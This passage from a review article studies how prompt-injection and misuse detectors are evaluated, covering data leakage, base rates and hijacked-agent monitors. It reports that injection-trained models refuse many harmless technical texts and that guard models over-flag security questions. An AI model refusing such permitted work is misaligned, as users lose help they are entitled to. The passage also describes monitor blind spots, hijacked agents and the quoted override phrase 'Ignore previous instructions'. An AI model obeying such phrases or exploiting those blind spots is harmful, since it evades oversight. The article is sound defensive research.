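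Across these studies, trigger words have the most effect in small detectors trained specifically on injections. In PIDS-Bench, the two general-purpose comparison models, Prompt Guard 2 and a small Llama Guard 3, flagged only 15% and 18% of the harmless security prompts, but they caught fewer than half of the injections. Training a language model itself to resist injections can similarly make it refuse harmless text. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that four such models refused between 25% and 71% of a small set of harmless technical texts.

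GPT-4o, used as a prompted classifier, had good detection and fairly few false alarms on both NotInject and the assistant prompts, although it still flagged 13% of NotInject. Probes relied heavily on sentence frames, and probably on trigger words, when everyday prompts were the only harmless class. They relied on these cues much less with matched harmless examples, at least in applications they had trained on. *Prompted to Discriminate* improved probes by adding a request to classify the text. The improvement remained when the request contained no attack vocabulary, which is a further reason not to attribute everything to trigger words.

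For developers, the hardest part of removing these shortcuts is finding the right harmless examples. A language model can easily write sentences around a list of suspicious words, and these reliably improve scores on tests made the same way. In PIDS-Bench, however, they barely improved scores on security questions that people had actually asked.

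## Audits of overlap between training and test data

Test items can inflate a classifier's score by resembling its training data, as in PIDS-Bench, or by repeating it. This kind of leakage can enter misuse data in several ways, and comparing the training and test texts reveals only some of them.

| Route | Example | Can comparing texts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | A benchmark's test prompts are among the training sources | Yes |
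| Near-copies and rewrites | One harmful request appears in a dozen jailbreak templates | Sometimes |
| Translations | The training data contain a Russian attack and the test its English version | Rarely |
| Same text generator | One model or script wrote both the training and the test attacks | Rarely |
| Tuning on the test set | Developers choose a threshold or instructions by their test score | No |
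| Later attacks in training | A random split puts December's jailbreaks in training and June's in the test | No, this takes dates |

Suppose a test contains 100 attacks, 20 of which are also in the training data. The classifier has memorised those 20 and catches them all. It catches 60% of the other 80, which is 48. Its measured recall is therefore 68%, eight points above its recall on new attacks. In general, if a share $\ell$ of the attacks has leaked,

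$$R_{\text{measured}} = \ell\,R_{\text{leaked}} + (1-\ell)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

and the inflation is $\ell\,(R_{\text{leaked}} - R_{\text{new}})$. Leaked items do no harm to the estimate if the classifier catches them no more often than new ones, and a leak of 20% can never add more than 20 points.

### How overlap checks work

Exact matching converts every text to lower case, collapses repeated spaces and looks for identical strings. It rarely reports a false match, but it misses any copy in which even one word has changed.

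N-gram containment tolerates small changes. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. If $G_n(t)$ is the set of n-grams in a test prompt and $G_n(d)$ the set in a training text, the containment is

$$C_n(t,d) = \frac{|G_n(t)\cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(t)|}$$

For example, the test prompt "explain how to pick a basic door lock" is a near-copy of the training prompt "please explain how to pick a cheap door lock". Three of the test prompt's six 3-grams ("explain how to", "how to pick" and "to pick a") also occur in the training prompt, so the containment is 0.5. An audit that flags values at or above a cut-off would catch this near-copy with a cut-off of 0.5 but miss it with a cut-off of 0.7.

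Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss more near-copies. A common rule flags any test item that shares 13 consecutive words with the training data, but many plain harmful requests are shorter than that. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which audits a code-search benchmark, explains that for items this short the rule compares the whole text. On one set of questions, the rule flagged the same short items as exact matching and no others.

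Filters that compare short n-grams can remove too much data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English. The first filter compared runs of four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data. Later, a strict rule for near-copies removed too many of the harmless prompts that had been deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic. Filters can flag good hard negatives like these as near-copies, so thorough cleaning can remove the examples that prevent false alarms.

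A grouped split puts all related items on the same side, which avoids the need to compare texts. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan datasets, gives the example of two adjacent slices of one tumour. They are different files, so a duplicate detector does not flag them, but they contain almost the same evidence. Keeping each patient's scans together solves this. Jailbreaks can be grouped in the same way, usually by the underlying request or the template.

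*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) shows how to split data by request. The researchers divided 808 harmful requests into two halves before applying 12 jailbreak methods to each request, which produced 9,696 prompts. Shuffling the finished prompts and then halving them would have put nearly every request in both training and test data, because the chance of all 12 versions of a request landing in the same half is about 1 in 2,000.

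Grouping by request alone still leaves the same templates in both the training and test data. In this study, seven of the 12 jailbreak methods were absent from training, six of them because the researchers' technique requires the original request to appear within the jailbreak prompt. Separating requests and templates completely would mean training on half the requests in half the templates, testing on the other half of each, and discarding the remaining half of the prompts. A grouped split also requires knowing what the items share. The released SAA attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues started from all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in their appended characters. A random split would have leaked the request even if no two attacks were identical, so the researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests.

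### Audits of guard models

Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 464,092 texts. While assembling the training data, they used 3-grams to compare candidate texts with four test sets, including Aegis 2.0. Their removal rules varied between stages, and the stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters. After training, they scanned every text in the training data against all but one of their test sets. To check the scan, they planted test items in the training data, and the scan found these items even after the researchers had cut 20% off the text.

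| Test set | Share overlapping with training data | Effect of removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 stays at 0.823, or falls to 0.809 with the strictest cut-off |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by 0.017 |

Of the 1,964 prompts in Aegis 2.0, 176 were substantive exact copies, even though the filter had covered that dataset. But removing the overlaps barely changed the scores. By the formula above, the model must have done about equally well on the overlapping items and the rest. The largest change was a drop on S-Eval, where the researchers removed a whole category of jailbreaks because its templates were in the training data. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of an easy category.

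Removing the flagged items tests only for leakage that the scan could detect. The model missed four of the 4,417 Russian injections, so its recall on the unflagged ones is still at least 99.9%. However, the test set came from a repository that also supplied training data, and some unflagged items may be close variants of training examples. Oblakov and colleagues therefore decline to treat the recall of 0.999 as an independent estimate.

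The scan can miss translated text because it compares words within one language. It found an overlap of only 0.07% for an English version of the same 4,417 injections. The model caught 88% of the English attacks, a lower rate than for the Russian ones. This could suggest that it had memorised the Russian attacks, but the smallest Qwen3Guard had an even larger difference, catching 89% in Russian and 73% in English. The comparison therefore neither confirms memorisation nor rules it out.

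Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found a much more damaging leak. They trained a Polish classifier for five categories of harmful text on 26,248 examples, then searched those examples for exact copies of items from six public benchmarks. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. Both test sets had been added to the training pool as ordinary sources, and nobody had noticed until the audit.

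Górski and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text in PL-Guard, but only 0.562 on a Polish version of PolyGuard that had no exact copies in the training data. The benchmarks differ in other ways, including machine translation in the second, so the gap does not measure memorisation. It still shows how misleading the first score would have been, and Górski and colleagues excluded PL-Guard from their results. They also removed 149 of 1,000 items from a cyberbullying benchmark, but warn that near-copies may remain because the benchmark and part of their training data came from the same original collection.

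Some audits have found no overlap of the kind they checked for. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a guard model that checks an agent's plan before each step. They compared its training data with tasks and tool descriptions from two benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm, and found no shared sequences of ten or more words. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, likewise found no complete duplicates in 17 test sets.

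Sun and colleagues take their result as evidence of generalisation rather than memorisation. The result makes verbatim copying unlikely, but GPT-5.4 had rewritten their training tasks from tasks in other benchmarks, and a rewrite can keep the goal and the order of steps without preserving any ten-word run. The audit covered the tasks and tools but not the two injection templates in the ASB tests, which both contain the stock phrase "Ignore previous instructions". A detector could recognise that phrase from other injection data without having seen the test tasks.

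### Test data from the same generator

The clearest evidence on shared generators comes from Liu's audit of PIGuard, the injection detector that scored very well on BIPIA. BIPIA divides its attack instructions into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of each instruction and found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. The test half would therefore pass a check for copied attacks.

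At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 97.9% of the injections when Liu used both halves of the instructions and 95.1% when he used only the test half. Avoiding the copied instructions made little difference because the same process had produced both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. PIGuard's training data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, so some of the surrounding documents were the same.

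Other detectors did far worse on the test half, where the next best, Sheltron, caught 57.2%. On injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task, PIGuard caught 93% and no other detector caught more than 39%. The detectors differ in design as well as training data, so shared origins may not explain the whole difference. But copied instructions alone do not explain PIGuard's score.

Developers can create the same advantage by imitating a benchmark. Górski and colleagues noticed that most prompts in their main benchmark, Gadzi Język, were commands, so they generated training prompts in that style. The training data contained none of the benchmark's 520 prompts, but removing all the synthetic examples cut the classifier's average F1 across the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472. Training on commands is sensible if real users write that way, but it means the benchmark no longer tests the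 classifier on an unfamiliar style.

A classifier can also learn to tell models apart by their generator fingerprints, the habits of wording that reveal which model wrote a text. This can happen when one model writes the harmful training examples and another writes the harmless ones. In one block of 600 role-play texts in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data, an uncensored Qwen model wrote the harmful replies and a smaller, standard Qwen model wrote the harmless ones. The block makes up about 0.1% of the data, so its effect was probably slight.

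Pairing attacks with harmless versions of the same text may still leave such fingerprints. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, so a detector can't rely on the page's topic or layout. To protect privacy, however, they had a language model rewrite the page while keeping the injection unchanged. The injection may therefore stand out as the only passage the model did not rewrite.

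We do not know whether detectors use generator fingerprints. The evidence on these fingerprints in safety data is mostly indirect, and none of these studies measures their effect separately. An experiment could do so by training one classifier on data where a single model wrote both classes, and another on data where just one class contains a second model's text. If the second classifier scored higher than the first on its own test data but lower on text from a third model, it would have learned the fingerprint.

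### Settings chosen on the test set

Górski and colleagues also show how tuning can change a ranking. Their classifier, with a threshold tuned for each category, had an average F1 of 0.699 on Gadzi Język, compared with 0.619 for Bielik Guard at its default threshold. When they tuned both systems on the same calibration data and tested them on the remaining prompts, Bielik Guard scored 0.782 and their classifier 0.712. The original lead had come from tuning only one system, and the uncertainty is too large to establish which is better.

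They had also selected their best model by its score on this benchmark. An overlap audit cannot detect this kind of leakage, because information about the benchmark reaches the model through the developers' choices, even if no benchmark text enters the training data.

Keeping one test set untouched until the end gives some protection. Three of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's test sets influenced decisions during development, and Oblakov and colleagues did not record how often they consulted each one. They reserved a fourth and used it once, on the finished model. On this set, the model missed 9% of the 156 injection attempts, compared with 11% and 21% of the harmful requests in two of the development sets. But it wrongly flagged 56% of the safe replies, compared with 4% and 19% in the same two sets.

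The safe replies in the reserved set were role-play continuations of jailbreaks, an unusual style, so the increase cannot be attributed to tuning alone. It still shows that the development results were a poor predictor of false alarms on this kind of text.

### Training on later attacks

A random split can also put attacks in the training data that are newer than some of those in the test data. TESSERACT found this temporal bias in tests of Android malware detectors. Time-ordered tests of misuse classifiers are still uncommon, partly because most jailbreak datasets have no timestamps.

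In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled a timestamped set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained weekly on its own predictions missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining.

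The decline is much smaller than most declines in the leave-one-dataset-out tests, which suggests that general-purpose jailbreaks written by people changed slowly during 2023. The way Piet and colleagues built the data may also have slowed the change. For part of the set, they sampled each day's jailbreaks according to their popularity on a sharing site, so a popular template could recur for months. They also left out automatically optimised attacks and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. The result shows how a detector's performance changes over time, but it doesn't measure how much a random split would have inflated its score.

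More recent data would allow a stronger test. Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ come from real websites that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each of these has a date, so a developer could train on earlier injections and test on later ones. Chen and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 133 new ones in the first nine months of 2026. Role manipulation grew from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations are not necessarily harder to detect, so only a test split by date would show whether these changes affect detection.

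### Public prompts and new ones

Most developers of guard models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the models' test scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young), described earlier, tested ten guard models on 1,445 public and newly written prompts. The table gives accuracy for six of the models. The last column gives an estimate of how large the accuracy gap between public and new prompts would be if each model were equally accurate on both within the same class.

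| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap expected from the class mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

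About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Llama Guard 3 passed 97% of all the harmless prompts but caught only 22% of the harmful ones, so its accuracy is lower on a set with a smaller share of harmless prompts, even if the harmful prompts are no harder. The difference in class mix explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3's accuracy gap between the public and new prompts and most of the smaller Granite model's, but very little of Qwen3Guard's.

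Contamination could explain the rest only if it were extensive. If Qwen3Guard classified every leaked prompt correctly and 33.8% of the others, about 86% of the public prompts would have to be leaked to produce its score of 91.0%. That is possible, since all of them were available online, but the new prompts also differ in style and difficulty. A typical public prompt asks openly for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A guard model that had memorised nothing could also fail to flag this request, and might even be right to pass it. The new prompts' labellers agreed closely, but their definition of harm may not match the one the model learned.

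Difficulty also varies among the public prompts. The ten models together got 9% to 28% of the prompts wrong in each JailbreakBench category, but 57% of the jailbreaks from TrustAIRLab, another public collection, so being public is not enough to make a prompt easy. Young also wrote the new prompts to test framings that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that the gap could reflect a distribution shift or overfitting to a style rather than memorised prompts.

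A fairer test would compare public prompts with new ones of the same style, class mix and difficulty, or compare prompts published before and after a model's training. Access to the training data would settle the question of copying more directly, but the developers of only two of the 15 injection detectors in Liu's study published enough for an audit.

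## Calculations and tests at realistic rates of misuse

Even when a test has no leaks, a provider needs to know how rare misuse is, as well as the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, to calculate what share of its flags are correct. In many of the test sets described so far, about half the examples are attacks, and the share in real traffic is far lower.

### From recall to precision

Suppose a classifier reads $N$ messages, a share $\pi$ of them harmful. It flags a share $R$ of the harmful messages (its recall) and a share $F$ of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That produces $\pi N R$ true alarms and $(1-\pi) N F$ false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels out:

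$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The ratio of true to false alarms is often easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The first factor depends on the traffic and the second on the classifier. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, the first factor is 1/9,999. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier must then be about 10,000 times as likely to flag a harmful message as a harmless one. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles this ratio, so the false-positive rate has to be very low.

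*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about attacks on computer networks. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson assumed the base rate rather than measured it, but the conclusion holds for any rare attack. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

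The same arithmetic applies to an AI provider. Suppose it receives 10 million messages in a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless messages. Its precision is therefore 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%.

Shire and Kim did this calculation for PIDS-Bench's DeBERTa detector, which had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out prompts. Its precision is 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an injection, 0.431 when one in 100 is, and 0.070 when one in 1,000 is. These figures imply that the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an injection as a harmless prompt.

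The calculations also assume that harmless traffic resembles the benchmark's ordinary harmless prompts. A company that sells programming tools may get many questions about security, and the detector flagged 31% of the public prompts of that kind. If such questions made up a tenth of harmless traffic, the false-positive rate would more than triple, and precision would be about 2% when one prompt in 1,000 is an injection.

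### Adding a second stage

A provider can send every flagged message to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose this second check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. In the example above, 855 true alarms and 200 false ones remain. Precision rises from 8% to 81%, and recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

This works only if the 2% applies to messages the first classifier has flagged. A developer who measures the second stage on ordinary harmless traffic may also get 2%, but that figure would be misleading, because the second stage mostly receives the harmless messages that look most like attacks. In this invented example, 1% of harmless messages are such lookalikes:

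| Harmless messages | Number per day | Flagged by the first stage | Flagged again by the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes | 100,000 | 8,000 (8%) | 3,200 (40%) |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 1,980 (0.02%) | 32 (1.6%) |

Tested alone on all harmless traffic, the first stage still has a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and the second about 2%. Together, they leave about 3,200 false alarms instead of 200, and precision is 21% instead of 81%. The two stages make their errors independently within each row, so the extra false alarms arise entirely because both stages more often misclassify the same kind of message. Training them on similar data could add more.

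Misses that the two stages share do less harm, because the second stage never receives the attacks that the first one missed. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the second will confirm a larger share of the attacks it does receive.

Real detectors seem to have trouble with the same kinds of prompts. All three detectors that Shire and Kim trained flagged many harmless security prompts, so using one to check another would probably remove fewer false alarms than we would expect from their separate error rates. Many of DeBERTa's false alarms also had very high scores, so a cascade that forwards only uncertain cases would treat them as clear attacks without checking them further.

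### Detectors of hijacked agents

Few tests of detectors vary how common attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share.

The detectors in this study, published in October, are meant to detect agents hijacked by a prompt injection. They score the record of each finished session, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. The main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold of each detector they trained so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They measured recall and false-positive rates on 831 attacked and 825 harmless test sessions,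 then used the formula above to calculate what precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacked.

| What the detector uses | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
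| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

AlignmentCheck, a classifier released by Meta, prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The table uses AlignmentCheck's own yes-or-no decision.

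The detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 0.004. The detector based on word frequencies appears to solve this problem because it had learned how the dataset was made. For example, "2026" occurred in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the AUC, so many other words must also have indicated the class.

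### Which harmless examples are in the test

Precision also depends on which harmless examples, or negatives, are in the test. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, so Abbasi and colleagues get three different precisions for it at the same 2% attack rate.

| Harmless sessions in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.117 |
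| Test mix, with 27% hard negatives | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

Going from the top row to the bottom one has about the same effect as making attacks three times rarer. A developer could triple a detector's reported precision by leaving harmless lookalikes out of the test. A provider can't keep them out of its traffic, so it would need to know what share of its harmless traffic resembles misuse.

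The rate of false alarms also depends on which harmless examples the developers trained on. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier on two sets of injections. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of the harmless NotInject prompts, but after they added part of NotInject to the training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the remaining ones. Given the results for hard negatives in PIDS-Bench, some of this improvement probably applies only to prompts written in NotInject's style.

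### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

All the figures so far assume that a detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same in real use. Abbasi and colleagues tested this assumption by hiding the names of a growing share of the tools in the test sessions, as if the agent had acquired new ones. Of three detectors, the one that uses the order of tool calls was the best when the tools were familiar, with an AUC of 0.936. When every tool was unfamiliar, its AUC fell to 0.674, the lowest of the three, while the simplest detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830. The ranking began to change when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

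Performance at the chosen thresholds fell even more. The false-positive rate of the detector that uses the order of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be below 3% even if it caught every attack.

Part of the cause was that the detector represents every unfamiliar tool by a single placeholder, which never appeared in training. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, and the AUC fell only to 0.794. But thresholds also failed for a detector that reads tool names as text and needs no placeholder. Holding out tasks while keeping the tools familiar made no clear difference, so testing only on new tasks would not have revealed the problem.

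Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52. The test used 2,294 recorded sessions that an attack had successfully hijacked and 392 without an attack. The same types of detector reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the sessions contain usable information. Some of that information is another shortcut, since at least one of five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the sessions without an attack.

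The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful hijack, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the failure. The drop is much larger than in Fomin's tests on omitted datasets, where the training data were more varied.

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark and had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both language models, though Meta had evaluated the detector's instructions there. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. The Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, so a provider could not predict its own false-positive rate from either figure. The two versions agreed on most AgentDojo sessions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69). Some of this agreement comes from both being correct, but the agreement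 is a further reason not to treat two language models as independent stages.

### Measured rates of harmful use

The 2% in that study and the 1 in 10,000 in the example above are assumptions, but public chat logs give some measured rates. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from websites where people try out and compare models. *WildChat* (2024) comes from a free service that gave people anonymous access to ChatGPT in exchange for their chat logs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public. All three studies used OpenAI's moderation tool to find harmful messages, and *WildChat* and *ShareChat* also used Detoxify, an open classifier of toxic language.

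| Chat log | Unit | What counts as harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Conversation | OpenAI's tool flags at least one message | 5% |
| *WildChat* | User message | OpenAI's tool flags it | 6.05% |
| *WildChat* | User message | Detoxify flags it | 8.12% |
| *WildChat* | User message | Both flag it | 3.73% |
| Yan and colleagues | User message | OpenAI's tool flags it | 2.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | User message | Detoxify flags it | 4.1% |

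None of these rates measures serious misuse. In *WildChat*, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. A provider trying to detect requests for help with weapons or hacking should expect a much lower rate.

The people in these logs are also unusual. *WildChat* acknowledges that anonymity may have attracted users who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that requires registration. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that users of the LMSYS sites were testing models and often began with adversarial or explicit prompts. Publicly shared chats may underrepresent such content, because people choose what to share.

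The definition of harm can greatly change the share of content a classifier flags. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same therapy dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 2%, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical guidance.

A rate of flags is also different from a rate of misuse. A classifier flags a share $q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$ of all messages, so the true prevalence is

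$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

In the example with 10 million messages, the classifier flags 0.109% of traffic, about 11 times the true prevalence of 0.01%. The formula can correct for this only if the provider knows the false-positive rate $F$ very precisely. If the provider believed that $F$ was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, its estimate of prevalence would be about twice the true value. An error in $F$ matters less for common kinds of content. *WildChat* checked messages that only one of the two classifiers had flagged and found that most were toxic.

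Providers publish counts of their enforcement actions. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes a later Anthropic figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. These reports don't give the total number of accounts, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The increase during 2025 could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection, and Anthropic can also ban accounts for reasons other than misuse, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

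Appeals don't measure how many bans were mistaken either. Anthropic received 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and overturned 1,500 bans, or 4% of those appealed. But users appealed only about 3% of all bans, and wrongly banned users may have opened another account instead of appealing.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

The rate of a behaviour can vary greatly with the unit used to measure it, as OpenAI's figures on users in distress show, although they do not concern misuse. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania as 0.07% of weekly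 users and 0.01% of messages.

The rate per user is higher in both cases, but this need not be true of misuse. If a few accounts send most of the harmful messages, the rate per account can be lower than the rate per message. In *WildChat*, 211 users sent the most common jailbreak prompt 3,903 times, while 531 users sent the second most common one 2,337 times, so counting users instead of uses reverses their ranking.

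The false-positive rate also depends on whether the unit is a message or an account. Suppose a provider flags an account whenever the classifier flags any of its messages. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message and independent errors, a harmless account that sends 100 messages has a $1 - 0.999^{100}$ chance of a false flag, or about 9.5%. In practice the errors would cluster, so a security researcher might get many false flags and most people none. Axelsson recognised the problem of choosing a unit, and treated ten log records as one event for the calculation.

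A provider also has to decide whether a failed injection counts as an attack. Hashmi and colleagues analysed 461,640 attacks that people submitted in a contest to hijack an email assistant. The assistant retrieved about 98% of the malicious emails, but only 0.72% of the attacks fully succeeded, which makes successful hijacks about 140 times rarer than attempts. Abbasi and colleagues count only successful hijacks as attacks, so their detectors need to ignore failed attempts.

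Prevalence can also change quickly. If a campaign by one group raised the share of harmful messages from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the example classifier's precision would rise from 8% to 47%. The number of alerts would grow by only about three quarters, because most of the original alerts were false. A provider that watched only the number of alerts could underestimate a tenfold increase in misuse.

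The calculation also assumes that recall stays at 90%, which is doubtful when the new messages share a template. The classifier may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and if it catches nearly none, the number of alerts would hardly change. Bursts of harmless messages can also distort the rate. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations in a later version of the WildChat data, and excluded data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational traffic.

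### When many false alarms are acceptable

A classifier with 8% precision can still be useful. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, the provider runs that check on 0.1% of its traffic, which costs little. Human review is much more expensive. At two minutes per message, reviewing 10,899 flags would take 363 hours of work a day, while reviewing the 1,055 left by the ideal second stage would take 35 hours.

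Reviewers also become less reliable when most alarms are false. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations and other plants would stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection at the time, and reviewers who only handle alerts might do better than a system administrator with other duties. Still, a provider can't assume that a reviewer will recognize the real misuse a classifier flags.

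A flag that blocks a request does more direct harm. As Shire and Kim note, a blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the model can't identify the request as harmless. Users also resent action taken without telling them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to inform users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national-security concerns.

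Blocking can still be right at low precision if a miss would be catastrophic. In the example, the classifier blocks about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile if stopping one harmful message prevents more harm than 11 mistaken blocks cause. Almost anyone would agree that it does when the message asks for help with a biological weapon. The argument is weaker if the person can rephrase the request or use another provider's model, because the block then prevents less harm.

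Catching the last few attacks also adds many more false alarms per attack than this average. At a 1% false-positive rate, the DeBERTa detector in PIDS-Bench caught 98.4% of injections, so allowing 5% could raise recall by at most 1.6 percentage points. With 10 million messages and 1,000 attacks, that would catch at most 16 more attacks and add 400,000 false alarms, or at least 25,000 for each additional attack. A provider might accept that for an automatic check that costs little to run on the most dangerous requests, but it would be hard to justify for blocking messages or banning accounts.

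## Results from commercial products and AI laboratories

A provider cares most about false-positive rates on its own traffic, which outside researchers can rarely use. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published results on their own traffic. Independent researchers have also compared commercial detectors with general language models not trained for the task.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

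Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers that detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. They deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. User traffic for training came from one Google product, and traffic for validation and testing came from another. The harmless test prompts were all about coding, but none of the harmless validation prompts were, so thresholds set on the validation data had to work on an unfamiliar kind of text.

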